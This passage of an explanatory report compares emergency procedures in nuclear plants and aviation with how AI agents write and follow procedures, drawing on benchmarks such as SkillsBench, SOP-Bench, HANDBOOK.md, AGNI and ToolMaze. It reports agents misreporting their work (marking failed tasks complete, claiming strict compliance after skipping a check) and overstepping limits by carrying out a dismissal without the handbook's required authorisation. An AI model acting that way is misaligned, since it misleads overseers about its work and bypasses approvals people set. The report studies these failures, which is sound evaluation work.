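After the accident, US regulators required plants to rewrite their emergency procedures around symptoms, meaning what the instruments show, so that operators could act before they knew the cause. In the version for reactors built by Westinghouse, the crew monitors six critical safety functions, in this order of priority:

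| Function | What the crew has to maintain |
|---|---|
| Subcriticality | The nuclear chain reaction stays shut down |
| Core cooling | Water carries enough heat away from the fuel |
| Heat sink | The heat has somewhere to go |
| Integrity | Pressure and rapid cooling do not crack the reactor vessel |
| Containment | The building keeps radioactive material inside |
| Inventory | The system holds the right amount of water |

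For each function, the crew answers a short series of yes/no questions about instrument readings to get a colour. Green means the function is safe, and red means it is in extreme danger and the crew must interrupt other work to restore it. At Three Mile Island, comparing the cooling water's temperature and pressure would have shown that the water was boiling, regardless of what the operators believed about the valve.

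This covers events that nobody listed, because many causes threaten the same few functions. Pumping in more water helps whether water is escaping through a stuck valve, a cracked pipe or a route no engineer has thought of. This is Ashby's case of one response dealing with many disturbances.

The approach depends on operators having working instruments and at least one effective response. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, a tsunami cut the power to instruments as well as pumps, so for some reactors the operators could no longer tell which functions they had lost. Restoring a function also may not repair the cause, so plants kept procedures for specific accidents and have crews monitor the safety functions while following them. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) found in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* that crews using the new procedures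 still had to work out for themselves what was happening and whether the steps suited it.

Aviation has a similar choice. Burian and colleagues distinguish checklists for tracing and fixing a malfunction from checklists for managing the whole situation, for example by alerting air traffic control and diverting to another airport. The difference matters because many crews treated the flight as normal again once they had finished the checklist for a broken system, as Burian and Barshi found. In a project for EASA, Europe's aviation safety regulator, the Dutch research institute NLR and the airline KLM developed one simple technique for pilots to use in any unexpected situation and tried it with forty KLM pilots.

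The online shop could borrow the idea by telling its agent to protect every completed order and at least one intact copy of the data. Before each step, the agent would check whether the step endangered either. It would then stop before restoring the 23-hour-old backup, because that would erase a day of orders. The truncated backup would be harder to catch because the success message was wrong, so the agent would have to count the orders in the backup.

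### Plans as resources

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, questioned whether plans control what people do at all. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she gives the example of someone about to canoe through rapids. The canoeist may plan to keep left, pass between two large rocks and then turn hard to the right, but once in the water they respond to the current with whatever skill they have. The plan is still useful because it puts them in a good position to use that skill. Suchman therefore describes plans as resources that people use together with what they see and know, not as programs that determine each move.

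Suchman watched people use a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system asked what job the user wanted to do, chose a plan for it, and treated each button press or opened cover as a step in that plan. It had no other information about the user. Sometimes a user misunderstood an instruction but happened to do something the system registered as the expected step. The system then displayed the next instruction, and the user carried on without realising anything was wrong.

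Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon objected in 1993 that this was no argument against planning by computers, because a program can also revise its plan as new information arrives. The photocopier's failures partly support their point, since the system had very little information to revise its plan with. Improvisation can also do more harm in some tasks than in others. A canoeist can adjust every stroke, but a pilot who improvises an engine shutdown may forget a step on the checklist.

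In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (2003), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker described a dilemma people face when a procedure may not fit the situation. They can keep following it despite signs that it doesn't fit, or they can adapt it without knowing enough about the situation, and the adaptation can go wrong. Afterwards, critics can blame them for being inflexible in the first case and for breaking the rules in the second.

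Dekker discusses Swissair flight 111, which caught fire near Halifax, Canada, in 1998. The crew worked through checklists and prepared to dump fuel instead of landing as fast as possible, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. The crash is weaker evidence of a failure to adapt than it seems. Burian and colleagues point out that the crew could not tell at first whether the odd smell came from a fire or from the air conditioning, and Canadian investigators concluded that even an immediate descent would not have got the aircraft down in time.

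Adapting can be just as dangerous as following a checklist that does not fit. In 1996 a blocked sensor gave the captain of a Boeing 757 a false airspeed reading. The crew agreed that the backup instrument was right but never used it to fly the aircraft manually. The first officer tried to level off with the autopilot while the engines produced too little power to hold altitude, and the aircraft crashed.

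Trained people can adapt when no procedure fits, as the pilots of United Airlines flight 232 did in 1989. An engine broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems, so the pilots lost their normal flight controls and had no procedure to follow. They steered by varying the power of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, where more than 180 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing.

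Dekker advises finding out why people depart from procedures and helping them judge better when and how to adapt. Pressure to comply reduces failed adaptations but can make people more likely to follow a procedure that does not fit.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

An agent with a runbook faces Dekker's dilemma too. It can fail by restoring the 23-hour-old backup when it should have adapted, or by trying to copy back only the forty damaged rows and overwriting good ones. Like the 747 pilots, it may also know the right response but not recognise that the situation calls for it. But none of these experiments tested an AI model, so we can't use the size of the drop in the pilots' performance to predict how much an agent's would drop.

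Some human errors have physical causes. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) reports that a startle can impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. A simulator study, *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, found that pilots who were more startled processed information more slowly. A language model has no adrenaline, so it should avoid this problem.

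Kinney found that poor performance in unexpected events was not associated with higher arousal, and the pilots in Landman and colleagues' experiment were not significantly more anxious during the surprise stall. Much of the pilots' difficulty seems to have come from misunderstanding the situation and having to correct that understanding. An AI agent could have the same difficulty, even without stress, if it interprets every new result in light of its original plan.

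People can also rely on their physical senses and skills. Pilots can feel an aircraft shake and smell smoke, and Burian and colleagues note that well-practised physical skills hold up under stress much better than reasoning does. The shop's agent receives only the information its tools return, so it is more like Suchman's photocopier than the canoeist, although, unlike the photocopier, it can request more information.

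Fear of consequences discourages people from taking reckless shortcuts, but one pilot in the NASA reports admitted that fear of being punished for a delay might have made them reluctant to shut down a burning engine. An AI agent has no job to lose, so any similar caution has to come from its training and instructions, or from limits on what its tools can do.

Pilots also have clear authority to deviate. US rules allow a captain to break any flight rule to the extent that an emergency requires. Burian and Barshi found, however, that some pilots did not use this authority, and that others cited it only after they had departed from company procedures. An agent has whatever permissions its operators give it, and it may be reluctant to use them, since DiSorbo and colleagues found models less willing than people to grant exceptions. If the shop wants its agent to repair forty rows when the runbook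 says to restore the whole backup, it has to allow direct changes to the live database. That permission would also let the agent damage the orders that the fault had left intact.

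## How well do models write and follow procedures?

Researchers have tested AI models on both writing and following procedures. In 2026, procedures that models wrote for themselves before starting a job usually lowered their success rate. Models followed short procedures fairly well and long ones much less reliably, although their scores on long ones have risen quickly.

### Procedures that models write

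Many agents now use packaged procedures called skills. A skill is a folder with a file of instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or examples, which the agent opens when a job seems to need it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help. The latest version of the benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields. Human contributors supplied the skills for each task, and a program checks the result.

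Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets the model act as an agent. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them. Every combination improved, with gains ranging from 4.1 percentage points (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) to 25.7 points (GLM 5.1).

The skills helped most when they supplied a specific method. In one task, the agent had to use river records to identify places at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents improvised statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. A skill that named the US Geological Survey's standard method and gave the exact function calls raised the pass rate to 68.5%. The average gain probably overstates the benefit of a typical skill, because Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter for quality and rejected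 tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

For three combinations, they also tested skills the model had written. One session of the agent received the task and a guide on how to write skills, with instructions not to solve the task. A fresh session then attempted the task using only those skills.

| Model and harness | No skills | Skills the model wrote | Skills people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
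| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Other tests found smaller losses. The first version of SkillsBench, from February 2026, tested seven agent-model pairs on 84 tasks, in 7,308 runs. Skills written by people raised the pass rate by 16.2 points, while skills written by the models lowered it by 1.3 points, from about 22.3% to 21.0%, across the five pairs tested with them. In October, *Skill^∞* (2026) reported a fall from 45.5% to 42.9% on the same benchmark.

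Bad advice was only part of the problem, because agents sometimes didn't read the skills at all. Li and colleagues examined a few runs chosen for their extreme results, and in 10 of the 12 that used Codex or Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. An unread skill should have little effect on the result, so this explains why the skills didn't help but not why scores fell.

In Claude Code, the agent wrote the skill in one session and did the task in a second. Both sessions shared a single attempt, and sometimes writing the skill used up the whole attempt. In one task, the agent had to convert a 3D model to another file format. It produced a correct conversion while preparing the skill, but saved the file only in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The attempt ended before the second session produced anything.

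When agents did use the skills, they sometimes relied on them too much. In a task about calculating an object's mass from a 3D scan, the model-written skill listed as a "critical gotcha" that the coordinates were in millimetres. Both runs that used this skill gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. A human contributor's skill warned against assuming millimetres. The example is not clear-cut, though, because a change to the scoring program ten days later made it accept the millimetre reading too.

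The most striking success was poor evidence that the model could write good procedures, because it had written its skill inside the environment used for scoring. The skill listed the faulty parts of the app and every item the scoring program would check, so it would have been little use for another task.

The main limit of these experiments is that the models wrote their skills before attempting the task or receiving any feedback, whereas people who write runbooks have usually done the job. *SkillGenBench* (2026) adds that the models already knew which task each skill was for and used it immediately, while an organisation needs procedures that work for future jobs. Feedback may matter a great deal, since skills that *Skill^∞* improved automatically reached 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for skills written by people.

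### What made a skill useful

Skills written by people helped in all eight fields, but the gains varied widely. The average gain was 28.8 points in natural science, 24.1 in media production and 18.9 in cybersecurity, but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn less about specialised scientific and security work in training, so instructions help them more in those fields.

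Longer skills were generally less useful:

| Length of the skill text | Gain in points | Pass rate with skills | Pass rate without skills | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 19.0 | 56.6% | 37.6% | 22 |
| Standard | 21.5 | 41.2% | 19.8% | 22 |
| Detailed | 14.5 | 53.8% | 39.3% | 38 |
| Comprehensive | 0.7 | 40.0% | 39.3% | 5 |

Tasks with four or more skills also gained less (10.1 points) than tasks with two or three (19.0 points). Both patterns fit Rasmusen's argument that every extra clause takes effort to read. But each row of the table covers different tasks, and only five tasks had comprehensive skills, so the difference may come partly from the tasks. A better test would give agents short and long versions of the same skill.

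On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with skills than without. Li and colleagues found that some of these skills prescribed a heavy method when a simple one would do, replaced an approach that already worked, or required software that the agent couldn't debug. They recommend that skill writers state when a skill applies and include a simpler fallback method. But the losses were small, and some may be due to chance. Each task had 54 runs with skills and 54 without, so the largest drop, 7.4 points, amounts to four runs.

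Agents also have to find the right skill. This was rarely a problem in SkillsBench, where the folder for each task held only relevant skills. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) let agents decide which skills to load, then added irrelevant ones from a collection of 34,000. Performance dropped substantially, even though the right skills were still available.

### Following a short procedure

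Most of the business procedures in *SOP-Bench* are only a few pages long. Amazon's researchers presented a version with 2,411 tasks at the KDD conference in August 2026. The score depends only on the agent's final answer.

Claude Opus 4 had the best average, 72.4%, using ReAct, a method in which the model writes out its reasoning between tool calls. Claude Opus 4.5, the newest model in the test, averaged 68.3% with the same method. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

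Results varied widely between procedures. The best agent was right every time when registering patients, but no agent scored above 58% at vetting business customers. Extra branches didn't necessarily lower scores. Claude Opus 4 scored 97% on an easy version of a procedure for detecting abuse of a referral scheme, which had three possible outcomes, and 96% on a hard version with seven. Irrelevant tools did more harm. On a procedure for labelling video, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 37% with only the six tools it needed and 20.8% with 26 available.

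Agents also gave little sign when they had failed. Claude Opus 4 marked at least 99% of the tasks in every procedure as complete, including the ones it got wrong. When vetting business customers, it marked every task complete but got 31% right. Someone who checked only whether the work was finished would miss these errors.

SOP-Maze, a collection from 2025, also contains business procedures. *SOP-Bench* notes that it lacks the tools and correct answers needed to test agents.

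### Following a long handbook

Company rules can run to a hundred pages, and most of them are irrelevant to any given task. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, tests agents under these conditions with 65 tasks set in ten invented companies. The agent gets a folder of files, simulated services such as email, chat and a calendar, and a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. A typical task is to deal with the day's unread emails according to the handbook.

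Each task has its own version of a handbook, with changes to details such as who can approve a dismissal, so an agent can't rely on rules it remembers from another task. A program then checks each run against an average of about 13 conditions. More than a quarter of them prohibit actions, such as emailing an insurer. A run passes only if it meets every condition.

| Date in 2026 | Best models | Runs passed |
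|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | about 22% |
| July | Claude Fable 5 | 36.2% |
| Late November | Gemini 4 Neon, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.3% |

The November scores, from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, are more than double the June scores. The tasks are public and in a format that developers can use for training, so some of the improvement could come from training on the test itself.

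Strict scoring makes small error rates look large. If an agent had a 95% chance of meeting each of 13 conditions, and its errors were independent, it would pass about 51% of runs. Allowing one missed condition raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 21.9% to about 46%. Panavas and colleagues argue against this allowance because the missed condition is often an approval or a hold, which the handbook exists to enforce.

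Surge AI's examples show how agents lose track of such rules. In one task, a vice-president's email ordered an employee's immediate dismissal. The handbook required written authorisation from one of two named people, and neither had given it. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in all three trials that Surge AI describes. In one of them, it searched for the authorisation, found none and still dismissed the employee.

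In another task, the handbook required a manager's approval for expenses above $5,000, and a junior analyst had approved their own $7,500 expense. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up who had posted the approval, but it confused the analyst with the finance controller while reasoning about the result and cleared the expense.

Gemini 3.5 Flash made a simpler mistake. It had to request an insurer's approval for a patient's treatment, and the handbook said to stop if the laboratory results were more than six months old. The results were one day too old, and their date was in the file's name. The agent never opened the file, but it sent the request and reported that it had followed the procedure strictly.

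Nearly all the failed runs that Panavas and colleagues read ended with a similar assurance. The researchers conclude that models treat the handbook as one more source of information that influences them less as the work goes on, and that they don't check each action against it. Telling a model to reason for longer didn't reliably fix this. The highest effort setting raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by three points but left GPT-5.5's unchanged and lowered GLM 5.2's. Panavas and colleagues didn't count how often each type of failure occurred. Their examples also involve models from mid-2026 or earlier, so newer models may fail in different ways.

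### Broken rules and missing rules

In all three examples, the handbook contained the right instruction and the agent failed to follow it. HANDBOOK.md is designed so that the handbook almost always contains the right instruction. During development, task builders changed any scoring condition that an agent couldn't meet by reading the handbook correctly. This makes the scoring fair, but it also removes situations in which the handbook gives no instruction or the wrong one.

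Some tasks do require the agent to depart from the handbook. In one, the agent must schedule interviews with departing employees after an email from the handbook's author changes the rules. The request states that the email takes priority, so an agent that reads everything still has written instructions to follow. In several tasks, the agent should put a request on hold, but only because a rule requires it.

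*SOP-Bench* is more mixed. It deliberately includes ambiguous instructions and thresholds that need interpretation, because real procedures have them. It cites a patient-registration procedure from a Texas university that tells staff to verify insurance in two separate steps but doesn't explain how, or why it takes two. Experienced staff can probably fill in the gaps. If an agent gets such a case wrong, the final score doesn't show whether it ignored a rule or guessed badly where there wasn't one.

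When an agent fails, an evaluator can check whether the procedure covered the case by giving a careful person only the documents and information the agent had. The agent failed to follow a rule if that person can find the required action in writing, but faced an unanticipated case if they have to infer the action from the procedure's purpose. To measure how agents handle unanticipated cases, evaluators need tests that deliberately break a plan's assumptions.

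### One author for the procedure and its tests

Good scores can also mislead when the same model or person writes the procedure, the test cases and the simulated tools. Anything the author overlooks can then be missing from all three.

Suppose the online shop has one model write its database runbook, 100 test incidents and a simulated backup program, all assuming that a success message means a complete backup. The runbook has no step for checking a backup's size, none of the test incidents involves a truncated backup, and the simulated program reports success only when the backup is complete. But the shop's real backup program can run out of space and still log a success. An agent can therefore pass all 100 tests and then restore only half the database in real use.

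Another thousand tests from the same model would probably make little difference. The share of unexpected cases in these tests, q in the earlier formula, is close to zero, although nobody chose to leave them out.

Tests would catch more of a runbook's oversights if different authors wrote the runbook, the test cases and the tools. Suppose a database repair depends on 100 assumptions, and each author has a 90% chance of thinking of any one of them. The runbook then overlooks about 10. If one author writes everything, the tests overlook the same 10. If three authors work independently, the tests expose an overlooked assumption when the test cases cover it and the tools allow it to fail. The chance of both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so only about two of the 10 stay hidden. The true benefit would be smaller because real authors share many assumptions, especially if they are models trained on similar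 text.

The benchmarks differ in how much of this risk they carry:

| Benchmark | Who wrote the procedures | Who made the test cases | What people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | Human contributors, from public sources or their own experience | Human contributors, using real data | That the task is realistic and solvable, and that the skill doesn't give away the answer |
| HANDBOOK.md | Domain experts, adapting real company policies | Domain experts | That a correct reading of the handbook can pass |
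| SOP-Bench | Domain experts, with revisions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | That each case follows the procedure's logic, and that the tools work |

The risk is clearest in SOP-Bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 revised the experts' drafts, then used the revised procedures to generate the test data and the tools. The tools can return only results stored in that data. The data does include edge cases and failures, and experts reviewed every case. But checking that a case agrees with the procedure can't reveal what the procedure leaves out. A reviewer would have to compare the procedure with the real job, which the experts were qualified to do but which is much harder.

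People can create the same problem without AI. For each task in HANDBOOK.md, task builders wrote the version of the handbook, the simulated company and the scoring conditions. Basing the original handbooks on real policies reduces the risk, because those policies contain rules that a task builder might not have thought of.

SkillsBench is partly protected because its skills draw on work that predates the tasks. Even so, the scoring program for the 3D scan task relied on an assumption about units that its maintainers later had to relax. A model had written a skill based on the opposite assumption, and the conflict was easier to notice because the skill and the scoring program had different authors.

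### Reading a plan and running it

Reviewers often judge a procedure by reading it, which tests less than running it. The millimetre warning was specific and confident, and a reviewer without the scan would have had little reason to question it. Li and colleagues rated publicly available skills on completeness, clarity, specificity and examples, all of which a reader can judge without running the skill. A reader looking for completeness might well prefer comprehensive skills, which helped agents least.

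Running a procedure can also expose assumptions that neither the author nor the reviewer has noticed, if the run uses the real system or a faithful copy. GitLab's backup procedure would have looked sensible on paper, but anyone who tried to restore a daily backup would have found that there was none, even without knowing why. A rehearsal with a simulated backup program that always produced a backup would have missed the problem.

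## How much does performance fall when an assumption breaks?

To recover from a broken assumption, an agent has to detect that something has changed, diagnose what changed, and revise its plan. Researchers use this sequence to analyse how robots and game-playing programs adapt to open-world novelty, which means changes their designers did not prepare them for.

Suppose a colleague moves the online shop's backups to a new folder and forgets to update the runbook. The agent looks in the old folder and finds it empty. To recover, it must detect from the empty folder that something is wrong, diagnose that the backups have moved, and revise its plan to restore from the new folder. An agent can succeed at one step and fail at the next. It may detect the problem but misidentify the cause, or find the right cause but continue with the old plan.

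Whether a change matters also depends on the agent's plan. For example, moving the backups doesn't affect an agent that switches to a standby copy of the database. If experimenters make changes at random, many will therefore have no effect and some will make the task impossible.

### Making one assumption false

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, avoid this problem by starting from a plan that worked. Their system, AGNI, uses tasks that an agent does through a command line, such as repairing a software installer or summarising log files. Each task has an instruction, a computer environment to work in, and a program that checks the result. AGNI makes a changed version of a task in five steps:

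1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 reads the attempts and lists assumptions that they relied on but the instruction did not guarantee, such as a folder being writable.
3. GPT-5.5 proposes changes that would each make an assumption false. For each promising change, it builds the altered environment and writes a new solution that should work there. The instruction and the standard for success stay the same.
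4. AGNI runs both solutions in the altered environment. The new one must succeed and the original one must fail.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times. At least one attempt must succeed, every success must involve adapting to the change, and no attempt may cheat the checking program.

The final test has 345 pairs of original and changed tasks. Of these, 140 come from a collection called Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.5 rated 72% of the changes at least four out of five for plausibility, but these ratings are only weak evidence of how often such changes happen in practice.

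In one task, the agent has to count the errors, warnings and information messages in log files. The changed version stores the files in a different text encoding, with extra zero bytes between the letters, so an ordinary search finds nothing. GPT-5.4-mini got counts of zero, inspected the bytes, worked out the encoding and reported the correct counts. In another run, GPT-5.5 also treated the zero counts as suspicious, but it repeated the search and concluded that the words weren't there.

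Another task requires a working login service. In the changed version, a setting points the service to a missing database file, so the program builds correctly but crashes when it starts. One GPT-5.5 run launched the program, read the error and fixed the setting. A second run checked only that the built program file existed, so it never saw the error.

Kimi-2.6 failed at the last step of recovering a lost edit to a biography. Git, the program that tracks versions of the files, had automatically reused an old decision to keep the earlier text and marked the conflict as resolved. Kimi-2.6 read the file and recognised that Git had kept the old biography, but it accepted the "resolved" status and saved the wrong version.

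### The size of the gap

Singh and colleagues use three measures, all based on the share of attempts that succeed:

- adaptation gap = success on the original task − success on the changed task
- disclosure gain = success on the changed task when the instruction describes the change − success when it doesn't
- recovery fraction = disclosure gain ÷ adaptation gap

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of original tasks, 60% of changed tasks, and 81% of changed tasks when the instruction describes the change. The adaptation gap is 30 percentage points, the disclosure gain is 21 points, and the recovery fraction is 70%.

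They tested seven models, with five attempts per task and at most 32 turns per attempt. Each cell below gives success on the original tasks, then on the changed ones:

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% → 74.5% | 93.2% → 71.7% | 88.8% → 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% → 61.9% | 65.0% → 39.5% | 75.9% → 46.6% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% → 74.7% | 83.6% → 58.3% | 73.8% → 61.4% |
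| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% → 74.2% | 70.2% → 49.3% | 66.0% → 54.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% → 29.4% | 52.7% → 17.6% | 28.0% → 13.3% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% → 35.5% | 48.3% → 16.6% | 40.0% → 16.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% → 23.6% | 32.4% → 10.3% | 21.1% → 6.9% |
| Average | 84.1% → 53.4% | 63.6% → 37.6% | 56.2% → 39.8% |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks in every set. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.5's failure rate rose more than eightfold, from 3.0% to 25.5%, even though its gap of 22.5 points was less than half of GPT-OSS-120B's 49.2.

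A model's score on the original tasks did not reliably predict its score on the changed ones. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 5 points on the original tasks and trailed it by 12 on the changed ones. The size of the drop between the two scores can also mislead, because a model that starts with a low score has fewer points to lose. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3's score fell by about half as many points as GPT-5.4-mini's, but it lost two-thirds of its successes, while GPT-5.4-mini lost two-fifths.

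AGNI keeps only changes that defeat the original solution and that GPT-5.5 can overcome at least once in eight attempts, so the gaps are not everyday failure rates. Discarding harmless changes widens the gaps, and discarding the hardest ones narrows them, particularly for GPT-5.5. Singh and colleagues also chose the final pairs to cover a range of difficulty, so the averages partly reflect that choice.

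The scores can still be used as approximations of the two failure rates in the earlier formula. With GPT-5.5's 3.0% and 25.5%, the overall failure rate would be about 3.2% if 1% of tasks contained such a change, and about 5.3% if 10% did. AGNI doesn't estimate that share, so an organisation would have to get it from its own records.

### Which step fails

Singh and colleagues repeated the Endless Terminals test, this time adding to the instruction a description of what had changed but no advice on how to deal with it. This recovered 71.7% of the adaptation gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. Agents could therefore do many of the changed tasks once they knew what was different. The rest of the gap came from the difficulty of doing the tasks even with that knowledge.

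A description of the change does the work of both detection and diagnosis, so this test can't separate them. To do that, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the runs turn by turn and mark which steps each agent completed. The results for two of the models show why the distinction matters:

| Step | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that something was wrong | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
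| Revised the plan successfully | 77.5% | 47.1% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised a problem about equally often. After recognising one, GPT-5.5 nearly always found the cause and a way around it, while Grok-4.20 failed to do so about two-fifths of the time.

Singh and colleagues emphasise this loss after recognition, but the strongest model, GPT-5.5, seems to fail mostly because it doesn't detect the change. It failed in 25.5% of its attempts, and in 19.4% of attempts it never recognised the change. Better diagnosis would therefore probably do little to prevent most of its failures.

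Weaker models often repeated what had just failed. Grok-4.20 did this at least once in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. Others stopped too soon. In 31% of runs, Mistral-Large-3 declared the task finished right after a failed or incomplete step.

Agents sometimes found a fix by trial and error, but they did better when they identified the cause first. GPT-5.5 completed the task 96% of the time when it revised its plan after a diagnosis, and 68% when it revised without one. For Grok-4.20, the figures were 64% and 20%. Diagnosis may not explain the whole difference, since changes that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to fix. The model used as the judge was also one of the agents being assessed, and it was told in advance what had changed.

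More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success on changed tasks rose from 41.5% at its lowest reasoning setting to 61.9% at its highest. Kimi-2.6 did best at a medium setting, with 74.7%, and fell to 70.8% at the highest.

### Training on changed environments

Singh and colleagues also tested whether practice with broken assumptions helps. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each task many times and training makes the more successful behaviour more likely. One version practised on 8,000 ordinary tasks. Others practised on 4,000 ordinary tasks and 4,000 changed ones. All were then tested on Endless Terminals tasks that they had not practised:

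| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 |
| Half ordinary, half changed versions of different tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 |
| Half ordinary, half changed versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 |
| The same pairs, with a label on every action | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 |

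Practice on the original tasks made the model much better at them but hardly helped with changed ones, so the gap between the two grew. Replacing half of the practice tasks with changed versions more than doubled success on changed tasks, with little or no loss on the original ones. The best version of the model also had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying, which presumably prompted it to consider what the command was for.

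Rewarding the model for how it worked, as well as for finishing the task, helped little and could make performance worse. One scheme gave extra reward when the model followed a failure with a "diagnose" or "revise" label and then tried new fixes. The model then used those labels soon after 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%. But the share of its commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%, and its success rate on changed tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%.

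AGNI produced the changes for both training and testing, so the model may have learned the kinds of change that AGNI tends to make. The benefit was small on TB-Lite, whose tasks come from a different source. Success on its changed tasks rose from 2.7% with ordinary practice to 5.0% with the matched pairs. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, improved from 24.6% to 35.5% on the changed Endless Terminals tasks.

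### Failures with and without an error message

AGNI's changes include some that produce an error message and some that don't. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, test these separately. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. A typical task is to look up a share price, convert it to euros and send someone the result. In the runs with faults, a tool that the agent is using gives one of four kinds of bad response:

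| | Transient: only the first call fails | Permanent: every call fails |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit fault | "Service temporarily unavailable". The agent should try again. | "Tool permanently removed". The agent should use another tool, or stop and report the problem if there is none. |
| Implicit fault | A price of −$50, once. The agent should ask again. | A price of −$50 every time. The agent should use another tool, or stop and report. |

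Zhu and colleagues designed the implicit faults so that an agent could spot them with common sense. For example, one tool returns Tokyo's weather when the agent asked about Beijing. Common sense would not reveal that the shop's backup was truncated.

They ran the tasks with a standard prompt, and ran the faulty versions again with a prompt that warned of possible failures. Where a cell below has two figures, they are the success rates without and with the warning:

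| Fault | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.25% | 77.00% | 69.75% |
| Explicit, transient | 59.75% → 65.25% | 49.00% → 75.50% | 68.00% → 71.25% |
| Explicit, permanent | 30.00% → 42.50% | 27.00% → 39.50% | 34.75% → 46.75% |
| Implicit, transient | 6.75% → 43.25% | 5.75% → 27.75% | 12.00% → 25.50% |
| Implicit, permanent | 9.00% → 34.00% | 6.00% → 25.25% | 9.75% → 19.75% |

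Without a warning, a single nonsensical response cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 71.25% to 6.75%, even though repeating the request would have returned the right data.

The standard prompt may have contributed to this. It included instructions to complete every part of the task and never to replace a tool's result with the agent's own knowledge, but none for stopping. This matters most in tasks with only one route, where the correct response to a permanent fault is to stop and report it. For explicit faults of this kind, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 9% of the time with the standard prompt and 60% with the warning.

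### How much a warning helps

The warning was also a short procedure for handling exceptions. It stated that tools might fail or return unexpected data, and that different combinations of tools might do the same job. Agents were asked to consider whether each result made sense, and to stop and explain if no available tool could do a required step. The warning did not identify the faulty tool or describe the fault.

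In their results, Zhu and colleagues call prompting a partial remedy. This fits the numbers better than their abstract, which describes replanning as a bottleneck that prompting does not address. Under implicit transient faults, the warning recovered 36.5 of the 64.5 points that Gemini 3.1 Pro had lost (57%), and 31% of what Claude Sonnet 4.6 had lost. It did not help MiniMax-M2.7, which scored 9.50% without the warning and 9.25% with it.

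The warning's few general sentences can't have taught Gemini that prices are never negative, so the model could presumably recognise many of these errors already but didn't check for them until prompted. When a model can recognise errors but doesn't check for them, a warning is an easy improvement. Even with the warning, agents across the nine models recovered from about 81% of explicit transient faults but only about 28% of implicit ones.

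Zhu and colleagues used the warning only for the faulty versions, so the experiment doesn't show whether it hurts performance when nothing is wrong. An agent that has to doubt every result might reject good data or waste time asking for it again.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that larger models won't solve the problem by themselves. They compared six open-weight models with published parameter counts, the measure of size used here. They fitted separate lines to success on tasks without faults and to the recovery rate, the share of faults that agents met and handled correctly. Each tenfold increase in size went with 17.85 more points of ordinary success but only 4.88 more points of recovery. From the ratio of these gains, they claim that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly with size than ordinary success does.

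That ratio is too uncertain to use for forecasts. It is based on only six models, which come from four developers and differ in training as well as size. The comparison also leaves out the Claude, Gemini and GPT models. Training could still improve performance faster than size does, since Qwen3-8B improved a great deal on AGNI's changed tasks without getting larger.

### Incomplete data in professional tasks

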